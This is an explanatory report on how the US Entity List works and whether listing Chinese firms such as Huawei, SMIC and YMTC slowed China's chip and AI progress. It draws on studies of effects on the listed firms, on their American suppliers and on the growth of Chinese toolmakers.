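# Did adding Chinese companies to the US Entity List slow China's chip and AI progress?

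## How the Entity List works and what the dispute is about

The Entity List is a US Commerce Department list of foreign companies, institutes and individuals to which nobody may send US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control agency, runs the list and grants licences. The list began in 1997 with four firms, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), and for years BIS used it narrowly, to flag buyers who might pass goods on to weapons programmes. In May 2019 BIS added Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and chips. Three administrations have since used the list against much of China's chip industry and several of its best-known AI companies.

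Whether listings slowed China's chip and AI progress is disputed. A listing is supposed to work in four steps: the listed firm loses its US-controlled supplies, it cannot find equivalents, it makes fewer or worse chips, and Chinese AI developers fall behind because they lack computing power. Any of these steps can fail. For example, if an unlisted Chinese firm buys the machines that a listed one no longer can, the listing hurts the listed firm but may not slow Chinese chipmaking overall.

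### From a committee vote to a licence decision

The End-User Review Committee decides which names go on the list. Commerce chairs the committee, and the State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, also sit on it. Under the broad test set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the committee needs a reasonable belief that a party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, but it does not need proof of an offence. When BIS listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other firms in Southeast Asia in November 2026, it cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) noted that the rule did not allege actual diversion.

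Any member agency may propose a name. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. It can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher interagency boards and finally to the President. Once the decision to list a name is final, BIS drafts the amendment for publication.

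The procedure sets no deadline for publication, and a company that the committee has approved for listing faces no new restriction until BIS publishes its name. In June 2026, the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies had been approved but not yet listed, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, Malay Mail, 2026).

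Once a listing is published, suppliers are legally responsible for complying with it. Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. Most entries require a licence for everything "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS enforces. That includes ordinary commercial products that the same supplier could ship to another Chinese buyer without a licence. Suppliers must also get a licence when the listed company is only an intermediary in the sale, and almost none of the usual licence exceptions apply.

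The review policy determines how much a listing hurts. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, and Albertson and colleagues report that the vast majority of Chinese firms on the list face this policy. Under case-by-case review BIS weighs each application on its merits. An entry can combine the two. For SMIC, China's most advanced contract manufacturer of logic chips, the presumption covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, which left most of its purchases open to approval. (Nanometre figures name generations, or nodes, of chipmaking process, and a smaller number means a more advanced one.)

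A presumption of denial does not stop all trade with a listed company. Huawei's listing carried this presumption from the first day, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* (2019). But BIS also issued a temporary general licence, which let some dealings with Huawei continue without individual applications, and kept renewing it until August 2020. The date of a listing is therefore a poor guide to when a company lost its supplies.

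### Goods made outside the United States

Huawei's listing had a larger gap, because the regulations in 2019 generally did not cover chips that foreign factories made with American machines. They covered goods made in or shipped from the United States, and foreign goods with enough American content. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two consequences. Intel, Qualcomm and other American companies kept selling Huawei many advanced chips they made abroad. More importantly, Huawei's design subsidiary HiSilicon used American software to design replacements for US chips, then had them made by foundries outside China that relied heavily on American equipment. Huawei's main foundry was TSMC of Taiwan.

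BIS responded with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. A general version of the rule already existed, but in May 2020 BIS wrote a new one for Huawei and tied it to the Entity List. According to Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security May 19, 2020* (2020), the new control applies when a supplier knows that a foreign-made item is going to an entity marked "footnote 1" on the list. Baker McKenzie's *US Government Extends Huawei Temporary General License to August 13, 2020* (2020) reports that the mark covers Huawei and 114 of its affiliates.

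The May version applied to chips that Huawei or HiSilicon had designed. TSMC now needed a licence to make them. Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips from foreign plants, and it stockpiled heavily. On August 17, 2020, BIS extended the rule to such off-the-shelf products. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2020) wrote that the change covered almost all transactions involving Huawei. On the same day, BIS listed 38 more Huawei affiliates, which brought the total above 150. It allowed some goods already in production to ship until September 14.

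"The Huawei listing" can mean either the May 2019 entry alone or that entry combined with the 2020 rule. Huawei's steep losses followed the 2020 rule. Only some entries carry a footnote like Huawei's. SMIC's December 2020 listing had no comparable footnote, so American toolmakers sometimes needed no licence to sell it machines they built in Singapore or Malaysia. In 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment and tightened controls on exports to 16 Chinese entities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

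### Who is on the list, and since when

The additions that matter most for chips and AI came over about six years.

| Date | Addition or change |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei and 68 affiliates |
| October 2019 | SenseTime, a developer of facial recognition and other AI |
| May and August 2020 | Foreign direct product rule for Huawei, then its extension |
| December 2020 | SMIC |
| December 2022 | YMTC, a maker of flash memory, and PXW, a chipmaking start-up linked to Huawei |
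| March 2023 | Inspur Group, a maker of servers |
| December 2024 | Several chip plants linked to Huawei, among 140 additions |
| January 2025 | Zhipu, a developer of large language models |
| March 2025 | Subsidiaries of Inspur, among 80 additions |

BIS listed these companies for different reasons, and not all of the entries were originally meant to slow China's chipmaking. It listed SenseTime over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Its first stated reason for listing Huawei was that the company had sold technology to Iran in breach of US sanctions and obstructed the investigation, and the initial security concern was 5G networks. The aim of keeping a company from reaching a particular process node became explicit with SMIC. The 36 entities described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* included many AI chip companies with ties to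 the Chinese military, and others that BIS thought might pass goods to Huawei. Progress in Chinese chips is therefore a poor measure of whether the SenseTime listing worked, though it is fair to ask how the listing affected Chinese AI.

Sources differ on how many Chinese parties are on the list. Albertson and colleagues give 1,097 out of 3,313 entries in January 2026, but find 1,227 with an address in China when they search the US government's combined screening database. WireScreen (2025), a company that sells data on Chinese firms, counted roughly 1,300 "China-related" parties in October 2025. Fredrikson's *Additions to Entity List* (2025) counts 54 Chinese entities among the 80 that BIS added in March 2025, while the Congressional Research Service counts 42. The counts differ partly because it can be unclear which parties are Chinese. For example, one of the seven firms listed in November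 2026 is a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba with an address in Singapore.

BIS added no more than 25 Chinese firms in any year before 2018 and has averaged 140 a year since, with a peak of 308 in 2024. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) found no additions of any nationality between October 2025 and late June 2026. BIS has also suspended its September 2025 affiliates rule until January 10, 2027. The rule would extend a listing to any company in which listed parties own at least half.

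### Controls that do not depend on the list

Two other measures were aimed at the same Chinese firms, and people often credit or blame the Entity List for their effects.

On October 7, 2022, BIS introduced countrywide controls, which restrict certain goods and uses for every buyer in China, listed or not. They covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. They also cut some chipmakers off from American spare parts, software updates, maintenance and expert advice. BIS has revised the controls repeatedly. In 2023 it tightened the performance thresholds after Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had produced slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. In 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the latest change, which concerns foreign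 data centres that give customers remote access to computing power.

As of June 2026, DeepSeek was not on the Entity List, but since October 2022 suppliers have needed a licence to sell Nvidia's H100 to any Chinese customer. A shortage of Nvidia chips at DeepSeek is therefore evidence about countrywide controls, not the list. SMIC is subject to both the list and the countrywide controls, so after October 2022 it is often impossible to say which one kept it from buying a given machine. The effect of the list alone is easiest to judge from May 2019 to October 2022.

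The other measure is the Dutch restriction on exporting extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China. These machines print the finest circuits on wafers, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes complete ones. According to CSIS, ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China when the first Trump administration reportedly reached an informal agreement with the Dutch government to refuse the export licence. This was in early 2020, months before BIS listed SMIC. SMIC's entry names EUV technology, but American companies are not the main suppliers of that technology, so any setback to China from lacking it is mostly due to Dutch licensing and the diplomacy behind it.

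### What "slowed" means

A listing slowed a company if the company advanced less than it would have without the listing. A company could trail TSMC for other reasons, and its chips could improve even if the listing slowed it. Suppose a chipmaker doubles its output of advanced chips in the three years after BIS lists it. The listing slowed the company if it would otherwise have tripled output, had no effect if it would have doubled output anyway, and backfired if it would have increased output by only 50 percent. The observed record is the same in all three cases because it doesn't show what would have happened without the listing.

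Economists try to estimate it from firms that BIS did not list. Albertson and colleagues use a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is

effect = (change at listed firms) − (change at similar unlisted firms over the same years).

The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups alike, such as a recession. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the listing. They might not have, because BIS picks large firms in strategic industries, which the Chinese government is also inclined to subsidise. The listing may also affect unlisted firms. If they take over orders that listed firms lose, the method overstates the damage to China as a whole. If wary American suppliers drop them too, it understates the damage.

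The most important companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei and SMIC, have no close Chinese equivalent that was left off it. Analysts instead compare a company's progress with its earlier growth, its own targets or the progress of foreign rivals, and each of these comparisons relies on a guess about what would have happened without the listing.

Testing the claim that listings sped up China's shift to domestic suppliers also requires estimating how much of that shift would have happened without them. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductor self-sufficiency a leading goal of its industrial policy in 2015, well before BIS listed Huawei. Some of the later investment would therefore have come regardless, though CSIS argues that the US measures of 2018 and 2019 turned self-sufficiency into a top national security priority.

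### The three positions

One camp argues that the listings slowed China's progress because American chips, design software and machines are hard to replace. In this view, a firm that loses them ends up smaller or less advanced than it would otherwise have been, even if it survives and keeps improving. Albertson and colleagues lean this way, concluding that listed firms have limited options for getting around their dependence on US supplies.

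A second camp thinks the aim was sound but the Entity List was too slow and too narrow. BIS adds companies one at a time, often after they have stockpiled, and their affiliates and suppliers can still buy what the listed companies cannot. McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that entity-based measures cannot keep pace on their own, and called for countrywide restrictions on all equipment capable of advanced production.

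The third view is that the listings backfired by costing American suppliers revenue that would have funded research and by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers they had passed over. Some who hold this view would rather sell China more American chips, to keep Chinese companies dependent on them. Critics usually reply that Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance and would have pushed foreign firms out as Chinese ones caught up.

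The first and third positions are partly compatible, because a listing could cut a company's output for several years and still leave China with a stronger domestic industry afterward.

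## What listing did to Chinese firms and their American suppliers

### Huawei

Huawei is the clearest case of a listed company losing business. Its worldwide revenue fell 28.5 percent from 2020 to 2021, according to CSIS. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, and in early 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million that year. HiSilicon, which designed processors for those phones, had 16 percent of the world's smartphone processor market in mid-2020, zero in mid-2022 and 4 percent in early 2025, according to *Backfire*, a report from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy.

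Most of the damage followed the 2020 rule changes rather than the 2019 listing. Huawei's revenue grew in the first year after the listing because a 12 percent rise in China outweighed a 14 percent fall elsewhere. Its revenue peaked in 2020. HiSilicon's share of processors also peaked about a year after the listing, shortly before TSMC had to stop making its chips.

The 2019 listing did some harm even without the later rules. It cut new Huawei phones off from Google's app store, which was critical for selling Android phones outside China (Fuller 2021, *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*). That probably explains part of the fall in Huawei's foreign revenue. But Washington was also pressing other governments to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, so the listing can't account for all of it.

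Some of Huawei's lost revenue moved to other companies. In late 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its budget phone brand, to a group of private and state-backed investors for about $15 billion. It also sold its Intel-based server business. Honor could buy foreign chips again after leaving Huawei. Huawei's share of phone sales in China fell from 38 percent in 2020 to about 5 percent in 2021. But ITIF argues that the later figures should include Honor, and the two companies together averaged 29 percent from 2022 to 2024. The controls still hurt Huawei, since it gave up the brand to save scarce chips for its more important products.

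Huawei's revenue had recovered to $124 billion by 2024, still below its peak, and 71 percent of it came from China, up from 59 percent in 2019. Its share of global phone shipments fell from 20 percent in 2019 to 4 percent at the end of 2024. Its telecoms equipment business, Washington's original security concern, held its market share, with 29 percent in early 2018 and 31 percent in 2024. Network equipment can use much less advanced chips than phones, and Huawei reserved much of its chip stockpile for it.

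ITIF concludes that Huawei is more innovative today than before the controls. It credits years of preparation, heavy research spending and state support, including about $30 billion for chip plants. This is good evidence that the controls failed to destroy Huawei, but much weaker evidence that they helped it, because Huawei might have grown even faster if it had kept TSMC as its manufacturer.

### The average listed firm

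Huawei is too unusual to represent the more than a thousand other Chinese parties on the list. Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, used company accounts to estimate the average effect of listing. They found some data for 660 of the 1,227 listed parties with Chinese addresses in Orbis, a commercial database of company finances, but only 149 had enough to analyse. Using data from 2012 to 2024, they compared these 149 with firms drawn from a pool of about 115,000 unlisted Chinese companies in the same 57 industries.

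BIS listed these firms in different years, which complicates the comparison. A firm that BIS listed in 2019 is a bad yardstick for one that it listed in 2022, because the first firm is already feeling the effects. The authors therefore used an estimator developed by the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna, which compares each year's newly listed firms only with firms that are not yet on the list. For firms listed in year *g*, the effect in a later year *t* is

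effect(*g*, *t*) = (average change at those firms from year *g* − 1 to year *t*) − (weighted average change over the same years at firms still unlisted in year *t*).

Each comparison firm gets the weight *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability that BIS would list a firm with its characteristics in year *g*. A probability of one half gives a weight of 1, and one tenth gives about 0.11, so the firms most like those BIS listed count most. The method then averages the effects across years.

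| Measure | Average effect over five years |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licences | −61 percent |
| Revenue | −58 percent |
| Cash | −51 percent |
| Cost of goods sold | −44 percent |
| Current liabilities | −42 percent |
| Total assets | −36 percent |
| Employment | −33 percent |
| Profit, solvency ratio, current ratio | No significant effect |

These figures measure how far the firms fell short of where they would otherwise have been, not how much they shrank. The gap in revenue grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent by the fifth, and the gap in employment grew from 17 to 64 percent. But the fifth-year figures cover only firms that BIS listed before 2020, so the gaps may have grown partly because those firms differed from the ones listed later.

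Listing shrinks firms but on average does not put them out of business, according to the study. The finding about survival is shaky because the sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after their listing, which excludes any that collapsed quickly.

For results by industry, the paper uses a second method suited to small groups. It pairs each listed firm with a randomly drawn unlisted one from the same industry, favouring firms of similar revenue, assets and profit, and repeats the draw many times. Revenue fell in every industry group, soonest in electronics and computers. Computer firms also cut staff sharply within a year, while electronics firms kept more workers per yuan of sales and their costs rose. Neither group showed a significant change in total assets, intangible assets or liabilities. The paper suggests that state support or easier access to Chinese finance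 may have protected some firms.

The study's biggest weakness for judging Chinese progress is that its data don't show whether listed firms moved business to new related companies. If a listed firm transfers half its orders to a new sister company, its revenue falls by half, but the owners lose nothing. The 58 percent therefore measures the named firm's loss, and the wider group could have lost much less. The study also doesn't separate the effect of listing from that of the countrywide controls of October 2022, which may have hit listed chip firms harder than their unlisted peers.

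Revenue is also an imperfect guide to what a firm can make. The paper found no significant effect on tangible fixed assets, which include factories and machines. For a chipmaker, these assets reflect productive capacity better than sales do, though a factory without spare parts or software updates may produce less than its book value implies.

### Research spending and patents

Several studies find that listed firms do more research. Albertson and colleagues cite four papers, by teams led by Shen, Anwar, Hu and He, which found that listing raised measures such as research intensity, patent filings and overall innovation performance. A fifth, by He and Lyu (2025), found that innovation also rose at other companies in a listed firm's business group. These results are compatible with the MITRE estimates, because a shrinking firm can still spend a larger share of its budget on replacing its American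 suppliers.

Research intensity is a misleading measure here because it divides research spending by revenue, so it rises when revenue falls. A firm that spends 10 yuan on research out of 100 in revenue has an intensity of 10 percent. If its revenue falls by 58 percent and its research budget doesn't change, its intensity jumps to 24 percent. Huawei's average intensity of 20 percent from 2019 to 2023 partly reflects its lost sales. Its absolute figures are better evidence that its research grew. ITIF reports record research spending in 2023 and 2024 and over 17,000 more research staff in 2024 than in 2019.

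A patent application describes an invention, but it doesn't show that the applicant can manufacture it in volume or at a competitive cost. Huawei filed a patent on EUV lithography in 2022, but according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), SMIC was still making its most advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines from ASML in early 2026. Patent counts can also miss progress, because chipmakers keep much of their manufacturing knowledge secret.

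Some of the extra research also went into replacing technology that firms could no longer buy. Huawei claims to have replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards. This work took engineering skill and made Huawei less vulnerable to further controls. But without the controls, Huawei could have bought many of those parts and had its engineers work on something new.

### The growth of Chinese toolmakers

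The best evidence that controls helped a Chinese industry comes from chipmaking equipment. Chinese chipmakers had long avoided domestic tools, because a small loss of yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) can cost more than a cheaper machine saves. Fuller cites an estimate that Chinese tools would have to offer a yield advantage of 10 percent or more before customers would switch. A chipmaker that fears losing its American supplier has a reason to accept a worse Chinese machine and help the manufacturer improve it.

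Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of China's chip equipment market differ widely. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* calculates that they supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment that chipmakers in China bought in 2023, but also cites a higher estimate from the research firm Bernstein. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives much larger shares for 2024 and 2025.

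| Year | Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 to 10 percent | Fuller |
| 2023 | 9.6 percent | CSIS, 2024 paper |
| 2023 | 15 percent | Bernstein |
| 2024 | 25 percent | CSIS, 2026 paper |
| 2025 | 35 percent | CSIS, 2026 paper |

A jump from 9.6 to 25 percent in one year is hard to believe, so the estimates probably cover different types of equipment or different buyers. They are all consistent with growth but don't give a reliable rate. Much of the growth is in tools for older chips.

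It is harder to say how much of this growth the Entity List caused. Fuller sees a direct link between Huawei's listing and Chinese policy. The first phase of China's national chip fund spent only 4.2 percent of its money on equipment and materials. The government planned to spend far more on them in the second phase, which began in July 2019, two months after the listing. CSIS dates the change in attitude earlier, to April 2018, when Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American chips. The memory chipmaker YMTC began replacing American suppliers in 2019, with more than 800 people working on the effort full-time. BIS did not list YMTC until December 2022, so the company was acting out of fear of future controls.

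The toolmakers' research budgets suggest that the controls were only part of the cause. Research spending at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly from 2015, well before the main controls, and somewhat more slowly after 2021. CSIS suggests that growth slowed because the later controls made it harder for Chinese toolmakers to get foreign parts and expertise, and because Chinese customers were stockpiling imported machines.

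American Affairs argues the opposite, that Chinese chipmakers would have stayed reluctant to use domestic tools without US controls. It forecasts that by 2028 every new chip plant in China will be able to run with half its tools made domestically. But it credits this shift mostly to the countrywide controls of October 2022. This makes sense, because a rule that threatens every advanced chipmaker creates many more customers for domestic tools than a listing that affects one company. Fuller similarly predicted in 2021 that wider sanctions would make Chinese and foreign firms more willing to cooperate on substitutes.

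### What American suppliers lost

ITIF estimates that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei from 2021 to 2024. Its calculation starts from an estimate that 33 percent of Huawei's operating costs went to American suppliers before the controls and 15 percent afterwards. If nothing else changed, American companies would lose $18 for every $100 of Huawei's costs.

ITIF then varied two assumptions to produce four scenarios. Huawei's sales either follow their actual path or grow at the average rate of Alphabet, Apple, Ericsson, Nokia and Microsoft. The American share of Huawei's costs either stays at 33 percent or falls to zero by 2027. The fall to zero assumes that Huawei was going to drop American technology anyway.

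Both starting percentages are uncertain. The 33 percent relies partly on Huawei's statement, in an article it published arguing against the ban, that it spent $11 billion on American suppliers in 2018. The 15 percent is a guess, because BIS does not publish the relevant licensing data. ITIF was cautious in choosing it, since anecdotal evidence suggested 5 to 10 percent, which would imply larger losses. The total is about $8 billion a year, or three-quarters of what Huawei said it spent in 2018, so it is at least plausible. But it leaves out any sales that American suppliers gained from Honor and Huawei's other rivals.

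Huawei was a modest customer for most suppliers. It accounted for 3 to 4 percent of sales at Texas Instruments in 2019, but 13 percent at Qorvo, which makes radio chips. By 2021, Huawei's share of Qorvo's sales had fallen to 5 percent.

Teradyne, an American maker of chip-testing machines, lost sales when Huawei switched to Advantest, a Japanese competitor that the American restrictions didn't cover. Huawei kept its access to chip-testing technology. Advantest's share of the world market rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 58 percent in 2024, and Teradyne's fell by a similar amount. Huawei's switch alone may not explain a shift that large, and a general downturn in the chip industry also contributed to Teradyne's falling revenue.

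*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is a broader study of 156 American companies whose Chinese customers BIS put on one of its lists. Over the 20 trading days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent more than a standard model of stock returns predicted, a loss in market value of about $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all of them. Over the following three years, the suppliers had 8.6 percent less revenue and 6.6 percent fewer employees than firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but they didn't significantly reduce investment.

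According to the study, the American suppliers didn't recover quickly because they dropped unlisted Chinese customers as well as listed ones, perhaps fearing that the unlisted customers would resell goods to listed firms, and didn't find enough new buyers elsewhere. The listed firms, by contrast, found new Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, though that count doesn't measure whether the new suppliers were as good as the old ones.

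The $130 billion reflects how investors valued the suppliers' future profits, including any fear of further controls, not money the companies had already lost. Crosignani and colleagues pool the Entity List with two other BIS lists, one of which is considerably milder, though the share-price result holds without the milder list. Their main estimates of revenue and employment leave out 17 suppliers whose strongest share-price reaction was not to the customer's first listing, which means they chose cases partly by the harm they were trying to measure. They report similar but less precise results with those suppliers included.

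CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the study's authors, accepts that controls cost American companies sales but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, Teradyne's experience is a reason to bring Japan into the controls. ITIF draws a similar lesson but adds that Washington should not impose such controls if its allies won't join.

### Industry warnings and record sales

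Companies that sell to China have a financial interest in looser controls, and their complaints often concern rules other than the Entity List. But Analog Devices, which makes chips for 5G networks, did raise the restrictions on Huawei in its 2020 annual report. It warned that they were leading customers to stockpile, switch suppliers or develop Chinese alternatives. Huawei provided only 2 to 3 percent of the company's sales, so its larger worry was how other customers would react. Annual reports tend to stress risks, though, because companies can be sued for not disclosing them.

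Nvidia's losses in China result mainly from countrywide limits on AI chips, not from the Entity List. In 2025 Washington blocked and later allowed sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. Beijing has since discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when Washington permits the sale.

The toolmakers' warnings also mostly concern the countrywide controls. In 2024 two members of Congress from California, where several toolmakers are based, wrote to the Commerce Department that some companies risked a "death spiral". In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) called this absurd. They showed that the first two years under the October 2022 controls were among the best ever for American toolmakers, whose revenue stayed near record levels during an industry downturn and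 whose profit margins widened. They accept that the controls have a cost, but consider it temporary and worthwhile.

Executives told investors much the same thing. The chief executive of Applied Materials estimated in 2024 that trade rules had shut the company out of more than 10 percent of the Chinese market, yet it was still growing faster than its industry. Lam Research lost perhaps its largest customer, a Chinese flash memory maker that was almost certainly YMTC, but sales to other buyers made up for the loss within about a year. Executives have reason to sound confident with investors and to stress harm when they lobby, but the reported revenue supports the optimistic account.

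The main reason for the record years, however, was China. According to CSIS, whose 2024 figure is an estimate, the three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, including the years after SMIC's listing. If American companies lost little because Chinese chipmakers kept buying, then the controls did not stop much equipment from reaching China. By contrast, when chip sales to Huawei ended in 2020, American suppliers lost a good customer and Huawei suffered serious damage.

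The controls may have had an effect despite strong sales, because many of the machines were for older types of chips that Washington had not tried to block. Some purchases were also stockpiling, which brings future sales forward. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive said that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less while they absorbed the machines they already had. Toolmakers have also told CSIS that their Chinese sales are rising but would be much higher if Chinese customers weren't replacing American equipment. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* attributes this switch to US controls being broader than those of America's allies, which makes American companies look like unreliable suppliers.

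Company revenue also doesn't show the loss to American manufacturing. In 2016 the three toolmakers' equipment sales in China were about 1.1 times the value of all such equipment shipped there from the United States. The ratio rose to 1.6 in 2021 and 3.1 in 2024 as the companies supplied more of the Chinese market from plants in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way to avoid the controls.

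## How listed firms kept getting chips and tools

Some of the Chinese sales that contributed to the toolmakers' record years went to companies that BIS had already listed or would list soon after. Much of this trade was legal. Listed firms bought chips and tools before the restrictions took effect, their suppliers obtained licences, and unlisted companies and foreign suppliers filled many of the remaining gaps.

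### Stockpiles

Huawei built up about two years' supply of chips before the tighter 2020 rules took full effect, according to CSIS. The stockpile delayed the harm from those rules but did not prevent it.

A stockpile of machines lasts longer than a stockpile of chips, because a factory can use the machines for years if it can get spare parts and repairs. CSIS reports that SMIC expanded and bought equipment aggressively both before and after its December 2020 listing. It may also have stored spare parts. YMTC had more than three years to prepare. It identified the foreign companies that supplied parts to the American toolmakers and began buying from those suppliers directly.

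Chinese buyers also stockpile when they see early signs of new controls. In late July 2024, Reuters reported that Washington was likely to restrict high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies were stockpiling it by early August, and the restriction came in December, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. That control applied to the whole country, but a slow Entity List decision gives buyers the same kind of warning.

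Stockpiling doesn't explain all of the buying. The bipartisan House Select Committee on the CCP investigated the five largest toolmakers for its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Some of them told the committee that customers elsewhere cut spending in 2023, which let the toolmakers ship orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. If so, part of the later surge came from a backlog and was not a response to new controls. But Chinese chipmakers may have placed some of those older orders because of SMIC's listing.

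### Licences

When the US listed SMIC, it applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nanometres and below, and few machines fit that description. Industry sources told CSIS that a factory moving from 14 nm to a more advanced node can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment. A supplier could therefore truthfully say in its licence application that a machine also suited older chips, and BIS frequently approved the sale.

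Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers and 113 worth $61 billion for Huawei's, according to a Reuters analysis that CSIS cites. These sums are the sales that BIS permitted, and suppliers may have delivered less. Huawei said it spent $11 billion on American suppliers in all of 2018, less than a fifth of the licensed amount, so deliveries to it in those six months were probably far below $61 billion. The licences also tended to cover less advanced chips, which helps explain why Huawei's revenue still fell steeply in 2021.

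BIS later became stricter with SMIC's most advanced plants, approving almost no applications to supply them after August 2021, according to CSIS's industry sources. But data from two toolmakers, included in the House Select Committee on the CCP's report, show that licences for SMIC as a whole continued.

| Applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates | One toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Another toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
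|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved 57 percent of the 262 applications and denied 10 percent. The committee did not know which items the licences covered, but thought they very likely excluded equipment for advanced chips. That is only partly reassuring, since SMIC could use many of the same machines to make both advanced and less advanced chips.

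YMTC's listing in December 2022 was much tougher. License applications for any item subject to US export rules faced a presumption of denial, so YMTC needed other companies to buy these items for it.

### Substitute firms

Industry sources told CSIS that after the listing, YMTC's network could still get most American equipment by buying it through shell companies. The most important of these was arguably XMC, a YMTC subsidiary that makes memory chips. BIS listed XMC two years later, but created a licence exception that lets suppliers keep selling it some less sensitive tools. CSIS doubts that BIS could stop XMC from buying machines for older chips and later using them to make high-bandwidth memory.

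Unlisted companies can act as substitutes by buying what a listed company no longer can, whether or not they belong to it. The House Select Committee on the CCP looked for such substitution in the sales of Lam Research, an American toolmaker. Its figures cover "restricted" firms, which it defines as firms on the Entity List, a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that limits investment, along with their known affiliates. The figures therefore include some firms that Lam may not have needed a licence to supply.

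| Share of Lam's revenue from China | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms already restricted when Lam sold to them | 29 percent | 7 percent |
| All firms restricted by February 2025 | 39 percent | 59 percent |

Lam's sales to already restricted firms fell by $900 million, while its sales to all firms restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The second group includes the first, so sales to the firms in it that Washington had not yet restricted must have risen by about $2.9 billion, from roughly 10 percent of Lam's Chinese revenue to 52 percent.

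The committee concludes that Lam "may have" redirected sales to companies that were taking over from restricted ones. Its main examples are SwaySure, PST and SiEn, three chipmakers with links to Huawei. Each was among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. The committee's leaders named them in a letter to the Commerce Department in October 2024, and BIS listed them that December. SwaySure and PST belong to a Shenzhen city investment company that also owns PXW, which BIS had listed two years earlier.

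Lam's figures don't prove that the new customers replaced the old ones. YMTC, probably the largest customer Lam lost, makes flash memory. According to Patel and colleagues, Lam's finance chief told investors in 2024 that the growth since 2023 had come from a different mix of customers, with almost no Chinese flash memory makers among them. SwaySure, for example, works on DRAM, the memory that computers use while running programs, and it might have bought the same machines even if BIS had never listed YMTC. The figures do show that Lam's equipment kept reaching companies that Washington soon judged dangerous.

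Substituting an unlisted plant for a listed one is easiest when the two are next to each other. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings connected by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. BIS had listed only one of the buildings. The other could import machines for older chips. A wafer from the listed building could in principle cross the bridge for one production step and then return. In Shenzhen, the unlisted Pengjin High-Tech was building a plant across the street from PXW.

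Huawei's network of chip plants, many of them not on the Entity List, was projected to spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, after buying almost none in 2022. More than half of that equipment came from American companies.

The layout of these sites would make sharing easy, but it doesn't show how much sharing happens. CSIS heard conflicting accounts from the industry. One source called illegal diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant". Others said that rumours that complete machines were being diverted were false, and that third parties, not American companies, had diverted the parts.

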